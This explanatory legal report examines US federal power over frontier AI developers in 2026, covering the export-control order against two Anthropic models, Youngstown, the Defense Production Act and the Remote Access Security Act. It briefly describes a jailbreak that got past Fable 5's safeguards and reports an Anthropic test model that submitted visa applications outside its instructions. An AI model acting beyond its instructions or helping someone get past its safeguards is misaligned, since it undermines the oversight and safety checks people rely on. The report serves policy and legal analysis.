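# US federal authority over frontier AI developers on national security grounds, and the legal design of an international oversight body

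## What federal authority over an AI developer would consist of

Federal authority over frontier AI developers is the United States government's legal power to get information from these companies, test their products, stop a release, or run the business. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. No federal statute licenses these companies, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign persons from accessing two Anthropic models. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts how Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

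The things a government can control depend on how a model is made and distributed. To train a model, a developer runs specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months. This training run produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who holds the weights can run it. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell remote access over the internet. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. All of this work depends on staff who know how to do it.

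Customs officers can stop chips at a border. Remote access ends when the developer cuts it off, which can happen quickly. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to do so. Nobody can recall model weights once outsiders have copied them. A training run is hard to detect from outside unless the company reports it. Export law also covers staff, because a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California has legally exported it, even though nothing left the country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export." The June restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

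Officials cite four dangers. The first, cyberattack capability, has prompted most of their actions so far. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos 5 model too dangerous for public release, and according to HSF Kramer, the model had reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. The second danger is that a model could supply expertise in biological or chemical weapons that an attacker lacks. The third is theft of the weights, since a foreign state that copied them would have the model without paying to train it and without the developer's safeguards. The fourth is loss of control, where a model acts outside its instructions. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the first case before the White House's new AI task force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

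Misuse, theft and loss of control call for different federal powers. Limits on foreign access would not stop an American from misusing a model to break into a hospital network. In a theft, the developer is the victim, so the useful power is the power to make it meet security standards. Loss of control can occur inside the company before any release and without any foreigner involved, so a government that can act only on exports or releases would act too late.

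### Four degrees of authority

The mildest power is to compel information, including logs of training runs, test results, incident reports and staff testimony, while the company's products stay on the market. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is building a system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Giving such warnings is not yet a legal duty. The task force's leaders have said they will not tolerate delayed notification, but by Stan's account its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

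Testing before release requires more, because the government needs access to the model itself. Evaluators can use an unreleased version remotely or hold the weights in a secure facility. Timing matters as much as access, because a test shortly before public launch misses the months in which a developer may already be using the model internally. The SAFE AI Act, a bill now in draft, would therefore place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Testing produces only findings, and Rasser insists that creating an evaluator and creating the authority to act on its findings are separate problems.

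The power to act is the power to block or recall a model. If the developer hosts the model, it can comply within hours by cutting off remote access. An open-weight model can be blocked only before its weights are published. A government can also intervene earlier, by withholding chips or forbidding a training run. The standing form of this power is a licensing regime, which forbids an activity until an authority permits it. The ad hoc form is an order against a model already in use, which also harms third parties such as customers. The public lost access to Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models, for 18 days, and one customer, Legion LegalTech, told a court that the loss was eroding its viability as a business.

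In the most extreme form of federal authority, the government directs or owns the company and decides which training runs go ahead, who gets the chips, and which staff may work on what. Seizure is the clearest example, but regulation can move in the same direction. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would let a federal office require developers to keep the growth of capabilities within set limits and maintain specified levels of human oversight. Those powers are much closer to management than to product safety regulation.

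The United States has not taken these steps in order. In June 2026 it blocked two models when it had only a voluntary arrangement for testing them.

### Where a command gets its force

A developer that receives a demand from Washington will first ask what kind of legal instrument it is. Four kinds matter.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Where its force comes from | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
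| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | The legislative powers in the Constitution | Congress, or a court that finds it unconstitutional |
| Agency rule | An agency, usually after public notice and comment | A statute that delegates the power | The agency, Congress, or a court that finds it outside the statute |
| Executive order | The President | A statute, or the President's own constitutional powers | A later President, Congress within its powers, or a court |
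| Company-specific order | An agency, by letter or formal finding against one firm | A statute or a rule already in force | The agency, Congress, or a court |

An executive order is an instruction from the President to officials. It reaches a private company only if a statute, or a power the Constitution gives the President directly, allows him to command that company. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is typical. In it, President Trump assigned tasks and deadlines to agencies, invited developers to take part voluntarily, and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

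Company-specific orders get less attention but can be more restrictive. The most important is the is-informed letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public rulemaking. BIS is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses. HSF Kramer notes that BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China, and warns that relying on them makes the rules volatile. Acting this quickly also reduces scrutiny. Commerce never officially published its June letter to Anthropic, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

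A pledge belongs in none of these rows. When six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but courts do not enforce moral obligations. Still, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to check that such commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators, which suggests that the firm's lawyers think the commitments can have consequences.

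### The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

The leading authority on how far a President can go against private industry is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). When the steelworkers' union announced a strike during the Korean War, President Truman feared for the army's supplies and ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize and operate most of the country's steel mills. Truman could have had the workers ordered back to work for eighty days under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains, but he chose not to use that law, which Congress had passed over his veto. He relied instead on his general powers as President and commander in chief.

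The mill owners sued and won six to three. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that the President's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. He concluded that Truman had in effect made a law, which is Congress's job. The government returned the mills immediately, and the strike that followed lasted more than 50 days, according to the National Constitution Center.

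Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence than on Black's opinion. Jackson thought the line between President and Congress was seldom as sharp as Black had drawn it, and he sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done.

The executive branch's power is greatest where Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has such authorisation when it refuses a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch control over exports of such goods. The exporter can win a challenge only by showing that the agency went beyond the statute or that the Constitution denies the power to the federal government altogether.

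Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". An order requiring every frontier developer to give new models to intelligence officials for testing before release would fall in this zone if no existing statute covered it. A court would then have little text to rely on. Jackson expected such cases to depend more on the pressure of events than on abstract theory, which gives a company's lawyers little guidance.

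The President's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he defies the expressed or implied will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category. An AI example could arise under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency. The act's Berman Amendment excludes informational materials from that power. If a court held that a model's output is informational material, a presidential order under the act to cut foreigners off from it would conflict with a limit Congress had set. Legion LegalTech has invoked the exclusion in its suit over the June order.

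In an AI case, the parties will mostly accept Jackson's scheme and dispute which category applies. Commerce cited the export-control statute in June so that it could claim authorisation from Congress, while Legion argues that no statute covers what it did. Invoking "national security" does not by itself create a power. Truman lost even though the country was at war and the war depended on the industry at issue. The phrase has legal effect mainly in statutes that use it, so the details of those statutes matter more than the gravity of the threat.

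### What each agency can do to a developer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the strongest tool, export licensing. It can require a licence to export controlled goods, software and technology, either through a general rule or through a letter to one firm, and wilful violation is a crime. Whether a foreigner querying a model on an American server counts as an "export" is disputed. BIS has no obvious authority over a training run that American staff carry out on chips in the United States.

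The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, has no power over a developer that refuses to cooperate. It was officially renamed after Trump ordered the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence", and NIST's page for it is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. By Rasser's count in July 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations and held pre-deployment agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had done this with roughly 30 staff and about $30 million in total since 2024. Any plan to give CAISI binding powers has to take that level of staffing and funding into account.

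The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and code-breaking arm, handles the classified side. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The label makes a model eligible for the voluntary review but imposes no duty on its developer.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, issues directives that bind civilian federal agencies. It can make those agencies patch a system or drop a product, as Homeland Security did in 2017 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A developer could lose government customers that way, but it could still sell to everyone else.

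The Pentagon, officially the Department of War, has power mainly as a buyer. It can write conditions into contracts, and it can designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, which bars the supplier's products from some or all government contracts on security grounds. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. The effect can extend well beyond the department's own purchases. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon.

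The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, has coordinated these efforts since October 2026. It is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Congress has given it no authority over developers, and its influence comes from the offices its members hold and from the President's attention.

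### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the government has blocked AI models once, through a company-specific order that it lifted on June 30. It otherwise relies on agreements and pressure. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The six signatories of the September accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Three proposals for a mandatory federal regime are before Congress. The Democratic majorities that take over in January are likely to subpoena both agencies and companies.

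People disagree about what the law already permits and what should replace the present arrangement. Some lawyers and officials hold that export-control law already covers AI models. Others cite the emergency statutes and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President prioritise, allocate and gather information on industrial production for national defense. The administration's declared policy is to keep review voluntary. The sponsors of the pending bills want Congress to create a mandatory regime, and Rasser proposes a statutory review agency. Another view is that this kind of authority should rest with an international organisation whose decisions bind its members, including the United States.

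## The view that export-control law already reaches AI models

The case for existing authority starts with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the one statute that officials have used to block an AI model. If the act covers models that foreigners access over the internet, the Commerce Department can already require licenses for most commercial releases, because nearly every frontier developer has foreign customers. If it covers only model weights, Commerce can do little more than stop developers from giving those weights to foreigners.

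### How an export control takes effect

Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains that the act is the permanent legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. Congress directed the President to control exports of "items", which the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021) defines as commodities, software and technology. It defines technology to include information, tangible or not, that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item.

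Someone can make an export by shipping or transmitting an item out of the country "in any manner", or by releasing technology or source code to a foreign person, which is called a deemed export. Citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain refugees do not count as foreign persons, so releasing source code to an engineer with a green card is not a deemed export. The regulations treat a deemed export as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

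BIS applies these definitions mainly through the Commerce Control List. Each entry describes a kind of item and gives it a classification number. An exporter uses its product's entry and the destination to work out whether it needs a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications along with BIS.

Part 744 of the regulations instead controls items by end use and end user. An item that is not on the list still needs a licence if it is going to, for example, a missile programme or Russian military intelligence. Part 744 also gives BIS the power to send is-informed letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent them fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule.

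A person who wilfully breaks these rules faces up to 20 years in prison, and a company that thinks BIS has got the law wrong has few ways to challenge it. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute businesses normally use to ask a court to set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency action. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or acted outside its powers altogether, but it must meet a high standard. When the Chinese textile maker Changji Esquel challenged its place on a BIS blacklist, the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2022 that the company had to show a plain breach of a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, not just offer a better reading of the statute than the agency's.

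### The AI Diffusion Rule

Until 2025, export controls applied to AI almost entirely through chips. In January of that year, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports by country and put model weights on the control list for the first time, as entry 4E091. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, except open-weight models. The "E" is the list's code for technology, so BIS had classified weights as technology, but it did not address whether using a model amounts to receiving one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the rule covered weights without addressing whether models themselves are technology.

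In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The repeal may be incomplete. Mayer Brown describes a policy of non-enforcement, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) likewise describes entry 4E091 as unenforced. Either way, BIS was applying no listed control on model weights when Anthropic released Fable 5 a year later.

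### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The company released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests) and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export of either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report of the text, adds that he threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.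 Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Britain's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating them, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Lutnick lifted the restriction in stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on June 26 he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list of recipients "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, and he left Fable 5 blocked. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, without an export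 order.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems in its models, help write standards for later ones, and tell officials about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. No statute imposes these duties, and no court had ruled on whether the order was legal.

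Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said it had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, because BIS does not necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters as for licence applications. Kessler also told the committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the administration's voluntary review, as S&P Global (2026) reports. On that view, export law gives developers a reason to take part in the voluntary review.

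### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The two sides disagree about what the method gave access to.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest statement of the government's position, which appears in Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. Kessler later testified that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, and he pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. Press reports also mentioned a fear that a China-linked group had reached Mythos, but Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this account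 had a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

Anthropic described the jailbreak as minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. After two weeks of testing, it reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report demonstrated one working attack, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

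Anthropic's comparison is more useful than Sacks's description because anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, and the government has published nothing similar. But it covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers happened to look for. A determined attacker might have used the same opening to do more.

The disagreement also bears on the law. Hoefer distinguishes two tests a government might apply, which are whether a model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere and whether it has a dangerous capability at all. Anthropic's defence works only under the first test. Congress leaned towards that test in the act's statement of policy, which calls for controls "only to the extent necessary" and describes unilateral controls as generally less effective when foreign sources widely supply the same items. The best counterargument is Hoefer's point that nobody can take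 a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Judicial review is also limited, so a company could do little with the policy statement in court.

### The government's legal case, tested against the text

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the act, which concerns emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security, at first seems to fit better. Congress authorised interim controls on these technologies, such as "informing a person that a license is required for export", which is what Lutnick did. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is an obvious candidate for such a control.

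The words around that example are a problem for this view. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, Commerce may control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires an interagency process with a notice and comment period. The control can be interim, but nothing in the section lets Commerce skip the identification. BIS has stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" because the sorting sometimes delayed controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*. That change does not remove the identification process. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Kessler's testimony does not settle their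 question, since he was comparing letters with licence applications.

Section 4817 also forbids Commerce to use this power on technology described in section 1702(b) of the same title, where the International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts informational materials. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the export regulations as lacking that exemption. Export controls in general do lack it, but Congress included it in section 4817, which Lutnick relied on.

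Lutnick also relied on 15 C.F.R. 744.22, the military-intelligence rule, which can be applied without notice and comment. It allows BIS to issue a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other named countries. The government can argue that any anonymous account in Toronto might belong to a Russian officer, and that a developer that cannot verify nationality cannot rule this out. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the finding of unacceptable risk some factual basis.

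But BIS drafted the rule, section 744.22, narrowly. It covers work such as developing, operating or repairing listed military items in support of an armed service's intelligence organisation, and it permits a licence requirement for "specific exports". Lutnick applied the requirement to every foreigner in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. BIS also reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, so if Anthropic had applied on behalf of a French hospital, it would have faced a presumption meant for hostile intelligence services.

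If Lutnick had wanted only to keep the models from foreign military intelligence services, the act would have given him a stronger legal basis. It lets the President control Americans' activities relating to those services, even when nothing is exported. BIS wrote that power into its regulations in January 2021. Commerce could probably use it to forbid a developer to serve Russian military intelligence by any means, but could not use it against the hospital.

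Both provisions Lutnick cited require an export, and showing that one occurred is the hardest part of the government's case. The government starts from the point, as Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, that export controls have always reached intangible technology and software. It can also argue that the definition of "export" is open-ended, because Congress wrote that the term *includes* the two kinds of transfer listed. But it must still identify what Anthropic sent to a user who typed a question and read the reply.

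One theory is that the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might count, because it is information necessary to use a controlled item. The user receives the answer, so the theory fits the ordinary meaning of "release". This is the government's best argument, but it supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued, which restricted whole models and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone build or use. The regulations also say "required" where the act says "necessary", and BIS defines "required" narrowly, as the part of the technology peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, so most chatbot answers would not qualify. Rozenshtein thinks that to ban all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters fail to stop the dangerous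 answers, which is the fact in dispute.

The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a competitor can rebuild the model's abilities from enough answers, giving it access starts to look like gradually releasing the model.

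*Harvard Law Review* replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an engineer with enough time can work back from it to the source. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, the *Review* argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat session one. The comparison is good but incomplete, because distillation may be a more practical way of copying than reverse engineering. The exclusion also applies only inside the United States, so a company that sends controlled object code to Paris has still exported software.

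BIS's past statements are a larger problem for the government. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software on a provider's servers is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology is not a release. An agency may change its position, but it would have trouble justifying criminal penalties for conduct that its published guidance treats as outside the rules.

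One argument on Anthropic's side is also weak. Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts published software, and *Harvard Law Review* considers this a plausible defense for a model with so many users. But subscribers to Fable 5 received only answers, not the program or its weights. The exemption fits an open-weight model much better, so export law has the least control over the models that are hardest to recall.

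### An engineer in San Francisco, a student in Ohio, an architect in Paris

The first case is a British engineer on a work visa who handles Fable 5's weights at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export control, and *Harvard Law Review* agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. Commerce can therefore require a licence, provided it has put a valid control on the weights. The military-intelligence rule would not provide that control, because the law treats this release as an export to Britain, which is not one of the countries that rule covers. Commerce would need section 4817 or a new entry on the control list. Rozenshtein warns that using the power could lock out the researchers who were needed to fix the flaw and, in the long run, drive foreign talent away from American developers.

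When an Indian graduate student in Columbus, Ohio, asks Fable 5 to debug a program, nothing leaves the country, so only the deemed-export rule could apply. The student sees none of Anthropic's weights or source code, so Anthropic has released nothing under that rule unless the answer is itself controlled technology. The restriction on foreign nationals inside the United States is therefore the weakest part of the June order. It probably also did the most damage inside the country, because Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones. If Lutnick had restricted only users abroad, Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses, however imperfectly, and kept most Americans connected.

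The government's position is slightly stronger if the user is an architect in Paris. The model's answer crosses a border, and the act covers transmission of an item out of the country "in any manner", whether or not anyone released anything. But Lutnick named the model as the item, and the model stayed on its server, a situation the three BIS opinions address. The result would change if Anthropic copied the weights to a data centre in France, because that would plainly be an export.

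Commerce could fix part of this problem without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests a public control under classification 0Y521, a holding category for items that do not yet have their own entry, which would show every developer which capabilities worry the government. The control would define the controlled item, but it would not make the architect's question an export.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that complained of losing Fable 5, brought these arguments to the federal district court in Washington on June 23. It is an American company based in San Jose, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so its position resembles the Paris architect's. Legion says that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic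 customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling in the case is publicly known as of early December 2026. The government can argue that nothing remains for a court to undo. Legion can answer that Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements and that Kessler has come close to promising to use the same tool again.

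If a judge does reach the merits, the standard in Changji Esquel will matter more than which side has the better definition of "release", because a court could disagree with Commerce about remote access and still find that Commerce violated no clear and mandatory limit. Legion has a stronger argument under Section 4817, where Congress required notice and comment and expressly barred controls on informational materials.

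### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, five months before the order, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to give Commerce the power that Lutnick later assumed he already had. The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, reports the vote count and lists the bill as awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

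The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* adds "remote access" alongside exports throughout the 2018 act. It defines the term as a foreign person's access to an item over a network, from a location other than the item's, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. That would cover the architect in Paris and, because the House did not require the user to be abroad, the student in Ohio.

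Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that Congress thinks current law falls short. Senator McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, says in the press release *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that BIS has "no authority to require a license" when foreigners use controlled chips remotely.

The inference has limits. One chamber's vote in 2026 does not determine what Congress meant in 2018, and courts are wary of interpreting a statute through later bills. McCormick was also talking about Chinese firms renting American chips in overseas data centres, not people chatting with a model. Still, the House vote matches what BIS had been telling companies since 2009, and the government has not yet identified anyone who read the law differently before June 2026.

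The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is much narrower than the House bill. It covers only items on the control list, only users tied to countries such as China and Russia, and only rented computing infrastructure, not finished services such as a chatbot. The power would expire after ten years. The Senate bill would not have authorised the June order. If Congress enacted it, the government's current position would be harder to defend, because Congress would have legislated on remote access without covering ordinary use of a model.

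## The view that production and emergency statutes suffice

Export-control law gives the government only doubtful authority over a model that stays on American servers, but two other statutes avoid this problem. The Defense Production Act (DPA) applies to American industry and does not require a foreigner to be involved. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies to most transactions with foreigners, even if nothing leaves the country.

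The fullest survey of such powers is the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum of July 2024. The institute's short answer was that a President could not track and license the chips, training and release of frontier models without new legislation. It also ranked the existing authorities by how useful they might be, including some that it doubted any President would use. It did not estimate how each would fare in court, so a high ranking does not mean that a use would be lawful.

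The institute ranked the DPA first, followed by export controls, emergency powers, conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers. It rated others, such as the Atomic Energy Act, as less promising. Export controls now belong first. In July 2024 the government was using the DPA to make developers report on their training runs, but Trump ended that in January 2025. In June 2026 Commerce used export law to block two models. Federal contracting has also become more important. The institute had in mind contract clauses that would make developers follow safety practices, but in 2026 the Pentagon used its position as a customer to press a developer to drop its own limits.

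### What survives of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to meet the demands of the Korean War. Only three of its seven titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title II let the President requisition property needed for defense until Congress let it lapse in 1953. Truman still had that power when he seized the steel mills, but his lawyers told the Supreme Court that the procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. A President who wanted to take over an AI developer today would lack that power, and the owners could argue that Congress had withdrawn it deliberately.

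The surviving powers all serve "national defense", which the Act defines to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Guarding the power grid against a model that can attack it fits that definition easily. The Act is less clear on what the government may do about the model.

Title I contains the powers to compel companies. The President can require a company to fill a defense order before its other orders. Agencies use this power by giving the contract a priority rating. The President can also require a company to accept a contract, and he can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he deems necessary or appropriate.

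Agencies use priority ratings regularly but have used the allocation power much less often. Officials used it in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts a finding by James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, that they barely used it afterwards. In April 2020, during the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) invoked the power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. The Institute for Law & AI overlooks this when it dates the last use to the Cold War.

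Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies. The Trump administration has used it heavily for energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $42 million award for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, paid out of $1 billion that Congress provided in 2025. The government could attach testing or reporting conditions to an award for an AI company, but the company could decline the money. A developer that raises billions from investors would have little reason to take it.

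The Pentagon has also used Title III to buy shares. In July 2025 it agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, which would make the Pentagon the largest shareholder. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) points out that the Act does not explicitly authorise equity investments. A similar stake in a frontier developer would give the government influence over the business, but only if the company agreed to sell.

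Among Title VII's general provisions, Section 705 lets the President obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Section 708 lets him approve voluntary agreements among competitors and gives those who carry them out a defense against antitrust suits. Developers could use such an agreement to share safety research or set a common pace for larger training runs, but none could be forced to join.

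### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden applied the DPA to AI developers in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. He told Commerce to require companies developing powerful general-purpose models to report on their training runs, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Commerce said in January 2024 that it had begun to collect this information.

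Republican politicians and some industry groups objected that the Defense Production Act was meant to promote production, not restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI found both arguments legally dubious. A reporting requirement does not restrict production, and section 705 can be used without a national emergency.

Past practice gives the critics a better argument. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defense-related industries and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, whereas Biden's order called for reports "on an ongoing basis". The statute also ties the power to the enforcement or administration of the DPA, so the government would have to explain which of the Act's other powers the reports helped it use. No court decided the question before Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

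Trump's decision did not change section 705, so a President could restore the reporting duty with a new order. This remains the most legally secure use of the DPA against a frontier developer, but it would only give the government information.

### Priority service, service without limits, and a retrained model

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to go much further on February 24, 2026, when he told Amodei he would invoke the DPA unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth had ordered that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

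Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth meant Title I, and he argues that the answer depends on what the government demands. If the Pentagon had asked only that Anthropic process its requests before those of other customers, settled law would have supported that, and agencies already place priority orders for software. Section 707 of the Act would also shield Anthropic from damages claims by customers whose requests were delayed. But the Pentagon already had access to Claude, and the dispute was over how it could use the model.

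The government was more likely demanding the same model without the contractual limits. It would argue that this is an existing product on different terms, since the weights and capabilities stay the same. Anthropic would argue that the limits are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

The Commerce regulation on priority orders, 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), helps Anthropic somewhat. A supplier may reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or one from a buyer who will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. The Pentagon had signed a contract on Anthropic's terms, which is decent evidence that those terms were established. However, the regulation lets Commerce direct otherwise, so the Commerce Secretary could remove these rights at Hegseth's request.

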